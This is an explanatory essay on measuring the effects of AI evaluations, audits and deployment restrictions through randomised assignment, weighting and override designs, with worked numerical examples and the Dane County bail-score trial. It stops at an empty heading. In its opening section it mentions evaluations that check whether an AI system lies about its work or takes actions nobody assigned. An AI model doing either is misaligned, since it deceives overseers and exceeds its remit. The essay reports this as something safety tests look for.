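# Randomising AI safety evaluations, audits and deployment restrictions to measure their effects

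## Why the record of safety decisions misleads about their effects

AI companies and governments use three main kinds of safety measure to keep AI systems from causing harm. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a bank's software or whether it lies about its own work. An audit is an outside check of a developer's systems, practices or safety claims. A deployment restriction delays or refuses a release, or limits who may use a system and which functions they get. These measures all take time and money, so developers and regulators eventually ask whether their past decisions worked. But safety measures mostly go to the systems that already worry people, which makes their effects hard to judge. If audited systems have more accidents than unaudited ones, the audits may have failed, or the auditors may simply have gone to the systems most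 likely to cause harm.

The measures could change outcomes in different ways. An evaluation has an effect only if people act on the result. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in September 2026 that when a system proves very capable at hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. When a system lies or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. A restriction works more directly, by limiting how many people can reach the system and misuse it.

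*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which reserves the word "audit" for outside checks with deep access to non-public information, describes two ways audits can make AI systems safer. The auditor can find faults that the developer fixes before release, or the developer, expecting a review, can put in better safeguards earlier. For the first, the paper points to tests that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran on systems before release. The testers found safety issues and the developers then dealt with them. This is decent evidence that outside testing leads to fixes, but it doesn't show how much harm the fixes prevented. The developers might have found the same faults a week later, or attackers might never have used them.

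The same proposal also shows why past decisions are poor evidence of their effects. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of audit for the most capable AI systems in general and a more demanding one for the companies closest to the state of the art. This is a sensible way to use auditors' time, but it means that the most heavily audited systems will be those that could do the most damage. Statisticians use the term confounding when a difference in outcomes comes from whatever led to a decision, not from the decision itself.

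### One release, two outcomes

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the standard way to make the question exact, using a model Holland credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. A single release of an AI system has two potential outcomes, one if it is audited and one if it is not. The effect of the audit on that release is the difference between them. The release is either audited or not, so nobody can observe both outcomes, or the effect. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

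One way around this problem is to find cases so alike that one can stand in for another. His example is a light switch. If you turn it on and then off, you have seen both outcomes, unless the bulb has been flickering by itself. Software comes closer to this than most things do, because a laboratory can reset a model and give it the same request with a safety filter on and then off. But the laboratory can't release the same system to the same public twice, once with an audit and once without, so this method can't answer the regulator's question.

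The other way is to ask about the average effect of audits instead of the effect in a single case. The average effect is the incident rate if every release were audited, minus the incident rate if none were. Records of past releases give only the incident rate among the releases that staff chose to audit and the rate among those they didn't, and these need not equal the two rates in the definition.

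### Two thousand invented releases

An invented example shows how far the record can differ from the true effect of audits. Suppose there are 2,000 releases, half high-risk and half low-risk. Without an audit, 40% of the high-risk releases and 10% of the low-risk ones would have a serious incident. With an audit, the rates would be 30% and 7.5%, so audits cut the risk by a quarter in both groups. The staff who assign the audits are good at spotting danger, and they audit 800 of the high-risk releases and 200 of the low-risk ones.

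| | Audited releases | Incidents | Unaudited releases | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Low-risk | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 255 (25.5%) | 1,000 | 160 (16%) |

Anyone who reads only the bottom row will conclude that audits raise the incident rate by 9.5 percentage points. The truth is that they lower it. If every release got an audit, 375 of the 2,000 would have an incident (18.75%); if none did, 500 would (25%). The average effect is a fall of 6.25 points. (Statisticians know this kind of reversal, where a comparison points one way in every subgroup and the other way in the total, as Simpson's paradox.)

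It helps to see exactly where the 9.5 points come from. Holland shows that the raw difference is the sum of a real effect and a gap in baselines. His version assumes that the effect is the same for every case, which is false here, but the subtraction still works if the effect in question is the one on the releases that got audits:

raw difference = effect on the audited releases + gap in baselines

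Without any audits, the 1,000 releases that staff picked would have had 340 incidents (34%) and the 1,000 they passed over would have had 160 (16%), a baseline gap of 18 points. The audits cut the rate for the picked releases to 25.5%, an effect of minus 8.5 points. The audited releases therefore still had a rate 9.5 points higher than the unaudited ones. If staff were better at finding dangerous systems, the baseline gap would be larger and their audits would look worse.

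In this example, comparing high-risk releases with high-risk releases and low-risk with low-risk shows the fall in both groups, because the table has a row for each. Real staff may act on a bad feeling about a demo, or a rumour about a rushed training run, that no file contains. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), a proposal for measuring harm from automated systems, discusses the E-value, the strength an unrecorded factor would need to explain a whole association by itself. The paper defines it as RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), where RR is the ratio of the two incident rates. Here RR is 25.5/16, or 1.59, and the E-value is about 2.6. An unrecorded factor would have to go with at least a 2.6-fold higher chance of an audit and a 2.6-fold higher chance of an incident. In the invented example, the factor "high-risk" goes with a fourfold rise in both, which is more than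 enough. We don't know whether real hunches are that strong, but people who assign audits try to make the link with risk as strong as they can.

The incident data are also incomplete. The same proposal notes that public databases of AI incidents favour highly visible events, and that the range of answers compatible with the data widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. Audited companies may well also notice and report more of what goes wrong, which would make audits look harmful for a second reason, unrelated to risk.

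### What a coin toss changes

Now suppose staff toss a fair coin for each of the 2,000 releases and audit those that come up heads. On average, the audited and unaudited groups will each contain 500 high-risk releases and 500 low-risk ones. The expected incident rate is 18.75% in the audited group and 25% in the unaudited group, and the difference is the true average effect of auditing.

This works because the coin's result has no connection with anything about the release, including its two potential outcomes. The releases that come up heads are therefore a fair stand-in for what would happen if all 2,000 got audits, and the tails are a fair stand-in for what would happen if none did. Nobody has to know which releases are high-risk. Nobody even has to have thought of risk groups. (The chances needn't be even, or the same for every release, so long as someone fixes them before the draw and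 the analyst weights each case accordingly.)

Medicine took up random assignment for a very similar reason. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (Deaton and Cartwright, 2018) recounts that Austin Bradford Hill used it in the first randomised medical trial, of the antibiotic streptomycin, because it stopped doctors from choosing patients by how much they seemed to need the drug. It also stopped doctors from overcompensating for that tendency. Deaton, an economist, and Cartwright, a philosopher of science, are mostly critical of the method's reputation, and they add that any other rule would also work if it kept hidden information out of the allocation.

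Assigning audits by coin flip gives better evidence of their effect than letting staff choose, but in this invented example it also prevents fewer serious incidents. The 2,000 releases would have 500 incidents with no audits. They had 415 when staff chose which releases to audit, and the expected total with a coin flip is 437.5. The coin flip leads to 22.5 more incidents than staff choice because half of the audits go to releases that had little need of them.

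### What random assignment does not guarantee

Random assignment makes two groups equal on average over endless repetitions of the draw, but a real trial draws only once, so its groups can still differ by chance. Deaton and Cartwright quote a claim in a manual from two development banks that a randomised evaluation has eliminated every other factor that might explain the result. They rightly call it false. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who introduced random assignment in farm experiments, warned in 1926 that most experimenters would be "shocked to find how far from equally the plots distribute themselves".

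Chance can also mislead in a smaller version of the invented example, with 40 releases, 20 of each kind, and 20 drawn by lot for an audit. About one draw in eighteen will put 13 or more of the 20 high-risk releases in the audited group. With exactly 13 there, the expected incident rates are 22.1% for the audited group and 20.5% for the rest, so audits again look harmful even though the draw was fair.

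A trial also needs enough releases to give a precise estimate. With 2,000 releases, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, how far it typically falls from the true effect) is about 1.8 points, so an effect of 6.25 points stands out. With 40 releases it is about 13 points, twice the size of the effect, and a regulator would learn almost nothing from the trial. As Deaton and Cartwright stress, random assignment does provide a sound basis for calculating the standard error, so an analyst of the 40 releases could at least report how uncertain the estimate is.

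Stratification can prevent some of these imbalances. Staff sort releases into risk groups and then draw separately within each group, which rules out a 13-to-7 split on risk. But somebody has to know beforehand which factors matter, and Deaton and Cartwright point out that part of randomisation's appeal was that it was supposed to work without such knowledge. They think experimenters should control the other causes directly if they know enough to do so, and randomise only if they don't.

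A randomised comparison can also fail after a fair draw. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways this can happen in trials that give only some participants access to an AI tool. The control group may use the tool anyway, effects may spill over from one participant to another, or the developer may update the model partway through. Trials of audits would have similar problems. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to carry good practices from one company to the next. If so, the unaudited companies get safer too, and the trial understates the effect of audits. A developer that knows it will be randomly assigned may also improve its safeguards before the draw. Because that improvement occurs in both groups, the difference between them does not include it.

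Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, draw on Deaton and Cartwright to argue that a successful trial supports a bounded claim about one intervention, one outcome and one setting. In their healthcare examples, a trial might show that AI-written summaries save doctors time without showing that the summaries keep the clinical meaning intact. A trial of AI-assisted diagnosis tests the model together with the clinicians who correct it, so it doesn't show how well the model works alone. The same limits apply to trials of safety measures. A fall in *reported* incidents doesn't establish a fall in harm, and a trial of audits tests a particular group of auditors together with developers who were willing to act on their findings.

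The average effect can also be the wrong number for a particular decision. In the invented example, audits lower the risk by 6.25 points on average, but by 10 points for high-risk releases and 2.5 for low-risk ones. A regulator deciding about one alarming system needs the 10-point figure. Holland says that if effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to a particular case, however carefully it is estimated.

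Mukundan and colleagues say that applying a result to new systems also requires an account of how the new setting differs from the old and of which causal relationships stay the same. Random assignment provides neither. In a well-known case from medicine, a long and well-run study without random assignment had favoured hormone replacement therapy for women after menopause, but the organisers of a later randomised trial stopped it early because the treatment seemed to be doing more harm than good. Many people concluded that the trial was right and the earlier study wrong. Deaton and Cartwright object that they did so simply because the earlier study had no random assignment, when they should have worked to reconcile the two. The problem is probably worse for AI, because a finding about audits of last year's models has to apply to models that can do things last year's could not.

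### Choosing by lot what to look at

Some AI safety proposals already involve random sampling, which does not measure effects. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (Msaouel, Lee and Thall, 2023) distinguishes it from random assignment, with which it is often confused. Random sampling means choosing by lot which cases to look at, and it shows how common something is in a population. To find out what a treatment changes, researchers can use random assignment, choosing by lot which cases get the treatment. A medical trial normally has only random assignment. Its patients are those who came to the clinic and met the entry rules, so it can compare treatments fairly among them but provides little information about patients in general.

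*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits for companies where AI systems do much of the research and the human staff may gradually stop understanding it. Auditors would check whether people still understand particular pieces of work. They could pick some pieces for their importance or because of warning signs, but the paper recommends choosing a share at random so that the company can track how understanding changes over time. If 5% of the work would fail such a check and failures are independent of each other, 14 random audits give about an even chance of catching at least one failure, 45 give a 90% chance and 90 give a 99% chance.

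That shows how much of the research people have lost track of, but not whether the audits make anyone understand it better. If the company also tracked what later happened to the pieces the lottery passed over, and compared them with the pieces it picked, the lottery would also serve as a small randomised trial of the audits. The extra work would mostly be following up the research that nobody audited, which an audit team otherwise has no reason to revisit.

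### Where people disagree

People draw three different conclusions from this. Some want developers and regulators to assign some safety measures at random, because no other method deals with the reasons that staff never wrote down. Others would leave the decisions to judgement and estimate the effects by carefully comparing similar cases. Both groups can cite *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies* (Rubin, 1972), which concludes that researchers should randomise whenever possible, but also that carefully controlled data without random assignment are reasonable and necessary in many cases. A third group accepts the statistical argument but opposes randomising wherever it could let a dangerous system through, because the 22.5 extra incidents would affect real people. The three groups disagree about whether the files contain the reasons staff really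 acted on, how much harm to allow in order to learn the effects, and whether there are enough comparable systems to learn anything by randomising.

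## The case for deciding some safety measures by lot

*Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) makes the fullest argument for randomising real government decisions. It proposes that legislatures and agencies try out new rules on randomly chosen people, companies or regions before deciding whether to keep them. The three law professors had stock-market rules, taxes and speed limits in mind, not AI, but they start from the same problem as a regulator looking back at past audits. Research on past policies, they write, often resembles a drug study in which the patients choose between the medicine and the placebo.

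Researchers usually try to fix this with regression, which compares cases while holding their recorded differences constant. Abramowicz and colleagues distrust it mainly because nobody can be sure the records contain everything that matters. Studies of existing schools in Kenya found that flip charts raised test scores, but a randomised study found no effect. In a study of school-choice lotteries, pupils who won a place did better than pupils who never entered, but no better than pupils who entered and lost. The apparent benefit of winning a place was due to the sort of pupil who enters.

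AI companies that volunteer for audits may be careful ones that would have had few incidents anyway, in which case a simple comparison with unaudited companies makes audits look more effective than they are. Sending auditors to the most worrying systems has the opposite effect. When both happen, a regulator can't tell whether the comparison overstates or understates the benefit of audits.

Regression also lets researchers choose which cases to include, what to hold constant and which groups to compare, and they are more likely to report a version that gives a statistically significant result. In a trial, the draw fixes the two groups before anyone has seen an outcome. I expect this to matter a good deal in AI safety, where developers and their critics would analyse the same few incident reports hoping for opposite results.

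### Randomise or explain

Abramowicz and colleagues want agencies to run a trial or explain why they didn't, in a document they call a randomisation impact statement. It would give the reasons for running the trial, the design, the results (including any disagreement among researchers about them) and the agency's reasons for thinking the results favour the new rule. An agency could skip the trial if the rule was trivial, the evidence was already overwhelming, the need was urgent or no trial could be informative.

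An AI regulator could probably claim urgency, or a shortage of comparable systems, for many of its measures, so the duty to explain might not produce many trials. But it would still force the regulator to state its reason for not running a trial, and Abramowicz and colleagues expect courts to review such reasons as they review other agency decisions. They also think a trial should have to meet a lower standard than a permanent rule, since it affects fewer people for a limited time and produces better information.

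Getting opponents to agree to a trial may be easier than getting them to agree on a policy. *Randomizing Regulation*, a short essay by the same three professors in The Regulatory Review, describes a trial as a way for legislators to settle a disagreement with a bet. The law would state in advance what happens after each result. Abramowicz (2008), in *Randomized Legal Experimentation*, had already argued for these "self-executing" experiments, reasoning that each side may expect the result to support it. Suppose a developer thinks mandatory audits waste months, and a regulator thinks they prevent accidents. They could agree that audits become permanent if companies chosen by lot to be audited have a fifth fewer serious incidents over two years than the other companies, and lapse otherwise.

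This only works when people disagree about facts. A legislator who would oppose audits whatever they achieved has no reason to sign, although Abramowicz and colleagues hope that refusing would eventually make legislators look unsure of their own predictions. The two sides also need to agree beforehand on a simple measure of success. The obvious measure for AI audits is the number of reported incidents, but it is a poor one if audited companies report more of what goes wrong.

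US regulators have run an experiment close to the kind the professors want. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission issued a rule that suspended certain limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall) for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000 share index. Officials sorted the companies by exchange and trading volume and took every third one, without asking for volunteers. The two groups traded under different rules from May 2005 to August 2007. The limits reduced short selling by about 8% and made no difference to the gap between buying and selling prices.

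Abramowicz and colleagues concede that, after the trial, defenders of the limits could still argue that the limits steady the market during a crash, which the trial couldn't easily test. A trial of AI audits would have the same weakness if people mainly want audits to prevent very rare disasters.

### Lotteries with known odds

The simplest rule is a plain lottery, like the coin toss in the earlier example, in which every release has the same chance of an audit. It measures the average effect over all the releases entered, which is a fall of 6.25 percentage points for the 2,000 in the example.

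A plain lottery wastes audits on releases that hardly need them. Staff can avoid most of the waste by basing the odds on a risk score that they record before the draw. Suppose they give each high-risk release an 80% chance of an audit and each low-risk release a 20% chance, and the counts happen to match the earlier ones. There are then 240 incidents among 800 audited high-risk releases, 15 among 200 audited low-risk releases, and 80 in each of the two unaudited groups.

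A raw comparison would still make audits look harmful, but the analyst now knows each release's odds and can correct for them. An audited low-risk release had a one-in-five chance of its audit, so it has to stand for five low-risk releases. An audited high-risk release stands for 1.25. This is inverse-probability weighting, and in symbols it looks like this:

rate if all were audited = (1/n) × Σ ZᵢYᵢ/pᵢ

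rate if none were audited = (1/n) × Σ (1 − Zᵢ)Yᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

Here n is the number of releases, Zᵢ is 1 if release i gets an audit and 0 if not, Yᵢ is 1 if it has an incident and 0 if not, and pᵢ is its chance of an audit. The estimated incident rate is (240/0.8 + 15/0.2)/2,000 = 18.75% with audits and (80/0.2 + 80/0.8)/2,000 = 25% without. These are the true rates, even though the same counts gave a misleading comparison earlier.

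The formula works because a release that would have an incident if audited adds 1/p to the first sum with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it adds one on average, whatever the value of p. An analyst without a lottery can do the same arithmetic with audit rates estimated from past records, but the answer will be right only if staff had no unrecorded reasons for auditing one high-risk release rather than another.

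The risk-score lottery is also as safe here as letting staff choose the audits. Both lead to 415 expected incidents, compared with 437.5 under a fair coin. With real staff, the lottery would do a little worse than this, because it would ignore any hunches that the score leaves out.

The odds can also change as evidence comes in. Abramowicz and colleagues describe how Google's advertising software starts showing the more successful of two adverts more often, but still sometimes shows the other. Similarly, a regulator could raise the odds of an audit if early results looked good. The weights would then depend on the odds at the time of each draw.

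### When the odds get close to zero

Weighting becomes unreliable when some releases have almost no chance of an audit. If a release has probability p of being audited and would have an incident if audited, it contributes 1/p to the sum when audited and zero otherwise. The variance of its contribution is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 when p is 50%, 19 when p is 5% and 99 when p is 1%.

In the example, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points when 20% of low-risk releases get an audit. The standard error rises to 3.5 points if only 2% get one, and to 9.5 points at 0.2%, which is larger than the effect itself.

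With odds of 0.2%, staff would audit two low-risk releases out of 1,000, and each would stand for 500. About 86% of the time, neither would have an incident, and the estimated incident rate with audits would be about 15%. If one did, the estimate would jump to about 40%. The method is still right on average, but no single trial would give an estimate close to the true rate of 18.75%. When p is zero, no low-risk releases are audited, so the data can't be used to estimate how audits affect them.

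Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, therefore require every case's probability of getting the measure to stay at least a fixed distance from both zero and one. They also use an "augmented" version of the estimator, which first predicts each case's outcome and then applies the weights only to the prediction errors. Good predictions leave smaller errors for the weights to magnify, but they can't make up for a group that never gets the measure.

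### Overriding a deliberate decision

Staff may not want a lottery, even one with sensible odds, to replace their judgement. They can instead decide each case as usual, write the decision down, and then reverse a few decisions at random. If each decision has a 5% chance of being reversed, a release that staff chose to audit has a 95% chance of being audited, and one they passed over has a 5% chance. These odds depend only on the written decision, so the weighting works even when staff decided on a hunch that nobody can explain.

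The economist Robin Hanson has suggested two overrides of this general kind for organisations that let betting markets guide their decisions, and describes both in Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*. In the older one, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show one, decides by flipping a coin. The coin therefore decides one case in 36 and reverses the decision in about one in 72. Because the coin can come down either way, this is a two-sided override. It measures the effect over all the cases, and also separately for the cases staff would have chosen and those they would have passed over.

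Hanson now prefers a one-sided override, in which the organisation randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would have accepted but never adopts a change it meant to reject. He thinks this does much less harm than overriding decisions in both directions, since occasionally missing a good change is less damaging than making a bad one.

A one-sided override can be used to estimate the effect only on cases that would have received the measure. If staff in the example randomly cancel 5% of the audits they order, they can compare the 50 releases whose audits were cancelled with the 950 that were audited and estimate the effect on the releases they pick, a fall of 8.5 points. They can't estimate the effect on the 1,000 releases they never considered auditing. They also can't add those 1,000 to the unaudited group, because that would bring back the confounding that the override removes.

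A random override can add a safety measure or remove one, and the difference matters a lot. Randomly cancelling audits removes protection from the releases that staff worry about most, and many people object to that on moral grounds. Two alternatives err on the side of caution. Staff could add an audit to 5% of the releases they meant to pass over, chosen at random. Or, if the "change" in Hanson's rule is the release of a new system, rejecting 5% of accepted changes means refusing or delaying a few releases that staff had already cleared.

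The following table applies each rule to the same 2,000 releases.

| Rule | Chance of an audit | Whose average effect it measures | True effect (points) | Standard error (points) | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 50% | All 2,000 | −6.25 | 1.8 | 437.5 |
| Risk-score lottery | 80% if high-risk, 20% if low-risk | All 2,000 | −6.25 | 2.2 | 415 |
| Two-sided override | 95% if staff chose an audit, 5% if not | All 2,000 | −6.25 | 4.2 | 417.25 |
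| Override that cancels audits | 95% if staff chose an audit, 0% if not | The 1,000 that staff picked | −8.5 | 6.8 | 419.25 |
| Override that adds audits | 100% if staff chose an audit, 5% if not | The 1,000 that staff passed over | −4 | 4.7 | 413 |

(Cancelling audits saves 50 of them and adding audits takes 50 more. The other rules use 1,000 each.)

Overrides change few decisions, so they add few incidents but give imprecise estimates. The two-sided override leads to only 2.25 more incidents than leaving everything to staff, but its standard error is two-thirds the size of the effect. An agency would have to run it over many more releases to learn much. The right rule also depends on what the agency wants to learn. Cancelling audits tests whether the existing ones are worth having, while adding audits tests whether to extend them. The agency would learn either answer sooner from a full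 lottery.

### Releases drawn for an audit that never get one

People in real trials also don't always follow the draw. Abramowicz and colleagues cite a study of class sizes in which some parents persuaded schools to move their children from large classes to small ones. In a trial of audits, a developer might refuse to let the auditors in.

Suppose the regulator draws 1,000 of the 2,000 releases for audit by a fair lottery, 500 from each risk group, and the developers of 200 high-risk releases then block the audit. Comparing the 800 audited releases with the 1,200 unaudited ones would overstate the audit's effect, because the unaudited group now includes the 200 blocked high-risk releases. The expected incident rates are 15.9% and 27.5%, a gap of 11.6 points, which is nearly twice the true average effect.

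The standard remedy is to keep every release in the group the draw assigned it to. The drawn releases, including the blocked ones, have an expected rate of 20.75%, compared with 25% for the rest. The difference of 4.25 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being drawn for an audit, whether or not the audit happens. This is the right number for a regulator who can order audits but can't force every developer to cooperate.

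A regulator who wants the effect of the audits themselves can correct for the refusals:

corrected effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share audited among the drawn − share audited among the rest)

This gives −4.25/(0.8 − 0), a reduction of about 5.3 points. That is smaller than the true average reduction of 6.25 points because the correction applies only to releases that get an audit if drawn, and relatively few of those are dangerous in this example. Abramowicz and colleagues call the correction imperfect for this reason.

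The formula also assumes that the draw changes incidents only through the audit. If being drawn leads some developers to fix a few things even though they refuse the audit, the formula wrongly counts the effect of those fixes as an effect of the audits. And if some releases that were not drawn get audited, perhaps because a large customer insists, the analyst must also assume that no release would be audited if it was not drawn but go unaudited if it was.

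### Showing the result at random

Choosing by lot which systems to evaluate measures the combined effect of the test and officials' response to it. If evaluated systems have no fewer incidents than the others, the test may have missed the danger, or officials may have ignored an accurate result. To tell these explanations apart, staff can evaluate every system and then draw lots to decide whether the official in charge of the release sees the result.

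Every system in both groups then has a test result on file. An analyst can pick out the systems with alarming results in each group and check whether officials who saw those results imposed more restrictions. If they did, the analyst can check whether the systems whose results they saw went on to have fewer incidents.

According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the lottery in this design must have known odds, and showing the official the result must affect the outcome only through the official's decision. If developers in both groups see their own results and fix faults, the trial is still valid, but it measures only what the official adds. If developers behave differently because they know whether the official has seen the result, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the official's decision.

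Hiding results at random is risky because somebody may know about a danger and keep it from the person deciding. Staff could always show the worst results, but the trial would then provide no evidence about the effect of showing them, because none would be hidden for comparison.

### The Dane County trial

Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, have used this design with real defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that rates an arrested person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or a new violent crime. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no money down.

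Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. Only one clerk knew which number would come next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, and the assignment worked like a lottery even though it wasn't strictly one. It ran for about 30 months from mid-2017. The first analysis covers 1,891 people from the first year, with twelve months of follow-up. It counts only each person's first arrest in the study, so that a judge's decision in one case is less likely to affect another.

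| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that showing the scores had little overall effect on decisions or outcomes. Law360, a legal news service, described an interim report on the same trial as finding that the scores did affect bail decisions. Both can be true, because the judges gave out as many signature bonds with the scores as without them, but to a somewhat different set of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues reanalysed a slightly updated version of the data and found that judges agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 75.5% when they saw it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

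It is hard to tell whether judges who saw the score chose better, because nobody can observe what a person held on cash bail would have done after an unconditional release. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this by using the random assignment, which means that both groups contain, on average, the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges who see the score correctly release more of those people, they must wrongly impose bail on that many fewer. The analyst can therefore calculate the change in wrongful bail decisions from the change in correct releases.

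Imai and colleagues' data on new crimes illustrate this. Judges released someone who then committed a crime in 22.4% of all cases without the score and 21.3% with it. They released someone who didn't in 52.4% of all cases without the score and 53.1% with it. Mistaken releases therefore fell by about 1.1 points and, by the argument above, mistaken bail decisions fell by about 0.7. The total fall in mistakes, 1.7 points before rounding, has a standard error of roughly 3.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise find no significant gain in accuracy for any of the three outcomes.

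The trial provided less evidence about letting the formula decide alone, because no group in it worked that way. When the judge and the formula disagreed, the data may not show what would have happened under the formula's choice, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible values. But the range was narrow enough to show that the formula alone would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well.

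These results come from interim data in one county, where judges already had a police officer's sworn account of each arrest, so we can't infer from them whether officials would ignore an alarming evaluation of an AI system. But they are a reason not to assume that a risk score improves decisions just because it contains useful information. The trial also took a lot of persuasion. Colleen Clark-Bernhardt, who managed it for the county, told Law360 that it would have failed without the support of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police. James Greiner, who runs the Harvard laboratory behind it, said that serious consequences are a reason to study something rigorously rather than avoid studying it.

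### Randomising the restriction as well

If showing evaluation results to officials made no difference to incidents, the officials might have ignored the results, or they might have imposed restrictions that don't work. A second lottery can help to tell these explanations apart. Besides drawing lots for who sees the results, the agency draws lots to start half of the systems with restricted access and half with open access. Officials can then change either setting.

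Abramowicz and colleagues proposed a similar two-by-two design for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts that followed the Enron scandal. Their trial would exempt some companies from the law's rules on internal controls, others from its rule that executives certify the accounts, a third group from both, and the rest from neither. The two provisions might have an effect only in combination, and a trial would have to test all the combinations to reveal this.

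Invented incident rates for AI releases show what the design can estimate:

| | Open by default | Restricted by default |
|---|---|---|
| Result hidden from the official | 25% | 20% |
| Result shown to the official | 22% | 14% |

Switching from the open default to the restricted one lowers the rate by 5 points when officials can't see the result. Showing them the result lowers it by 3 points under the open default. Doing both lowers it by 11 points, 3 more than the two effects added together, perhaps because officials who see the result know which restrictions to keep.

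Officials can override the default, so its effect is an intention-to-treat effect. Suppose that, with results hidden, 70% of systems end up restricted under the restricted default and 30% under the open one. Dividing the 5-point fall by the difference between these shares, 0.4, gives a fall of 12.5 points for the systems whose restrictions depended on the default.

Because every system has a test result on file, the agency can also estimate the effect of restrictions separately for systems with alarming results and those with reassuring results. If restrictions prevent just as many incidents among those with reassuring results, the evaluation isn't identifying the systems that most need restricting, even if it predicts incidents well. All of this takes a lot of data, and estimating how far the two measures strengthen each other takes about four times as many releases as estimating the average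 effect of either one with the same precision.

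## The case for measuring effects without lotteries

A regulator who runs a trial has to wait for its results and let a lottery decide some cases that staff would have decided better. Studying decisions that people have already made avoids both problems. Researchers can also use this approach for decisions that nobody would leave to a lottery, such as whether to release a system that seems able to help build a weapon. Observational studies convinced almost everyone that smoking causes lung cancer, though researchers never assigned anyone to smoke.

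People who favour careful observation think an analyst can correct for confounding after the fact. They think this is easier in AI than in most fields because companies keep detailed records and can rerun their software.

### Comparing like with like

The most common method is adjustment, which compares cases with similar records and averages the differences. In the example of 2,000 releases, audits lowered the incident rate by 10 percentage points among high-risk releases (from 40% to 30%) and by 2.5 among low-risk ones (from 10% to 7.5%). Each group makes up half of the releases, so adjustment gives the true average effect, a fall of 6.25 points, without a lottery.

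In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) set out two conditions that adjustment has to meet, unconfoundedness and overlap. Unconfoundedness means that among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the measure was assigned as if at random. Overlap means that every kind of case appears both with and without the measure.

These conditions pull against each other. If staff followed a written rule to the letter, two releases with the same file would always get the same decision, and no audited release would have an unaudited counterpart. When two such releases did get different decisions, something outside the file made the difference. If it was an auditor's holiday, chance did the work of a lottery. If it was somebody's bad feeling about one of them, the comparison fails. (Some people make a parallel claim about betting markets, which they think need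 no random decisions if the people deciding also trade.)

Suppose the 1,000 high-risk releases in the example are of two kinds that staff can tell apart but that look the same in the records.

| High-risk releases | Incident rate without an audit | Incident rate with an audit | Staff audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse half (500) | 60% | 45% | All 500 |
| Milder half (500) | 20% | 15% | 300 |

Audits still cut the risk by a quarter, and by 10 points on average. But the 800 audited high-risk releases have 270 incidents (33.75%), while the 200 unaudited ones, all of them mild, have 40 (20%). An analyst who compares audited with unaudited releases within the high-risk group will conclude that audits raise the incident rate by 13.75 points. Averaging this with the result for the low-risk group gives a rise of 5.6 points across all 2,000 releases. The raw comparison gives a rise of 16.5 points,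 so adjustment removes a good part of the error. A regulator who trusted the adjusted figure would still abolish the audits, even though they reduce incidents.

Having staff write down their hunches would solve only part of the problem. The analyst could then compare audited and unaudited releases among the milder ones and find a fall of 5 points. But staff audited all of the most dangerous releases, so the analyst would have no unaudited ones to compare them with and could not measure the 15-point effect there.

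Mukundan and colleagues give a standard formula for the error that an omitted factor causes:

b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

Here X₁ is the audit and X₂ is the hunch (1 for the worse half, 0 for the milder). The analyst estimates b₁, but would estimate β₁ if the hunch were recorded. β₂ is the difference in incident rates between worse and milder releases with the same audit status, which is 45 − 15 = 30 points. For a measure that a release either gets or doesn't, the fraction is the share of worse releases among the audited (62.5%) minus their share among the unaudited (zero). The error is therefore 30 × 0.625 = 18.75 points, which makes a 5-point fall in the incident rate look like a 13.75-point rise.

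An analyst without the hunch can't calculate either part of that product. Collecting more files of the same kind doesn't help, because they would fit perfectly whether audits cause incidents or staff audit the worst releases. Mukundan and colleagues point out that when two explanations imply the same observations, only new kinds of evidence or justified assumptions can decide between them.

Analysts can at least look for warning signs with placebo tests, which Imbens and Xu recommend. These tests check for an "effect" on something the measure couldn't have changed. For audits, that could be incidents involving each developer's previous system, before any audit took place. If audited developers already had more of these incidents than unaudited developers in the same risk group, the file is probably missing something important. A clean result is less informative, because a worry about a new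 capability wouldn't show up in the record of older systems.

### Checking the answers against trials

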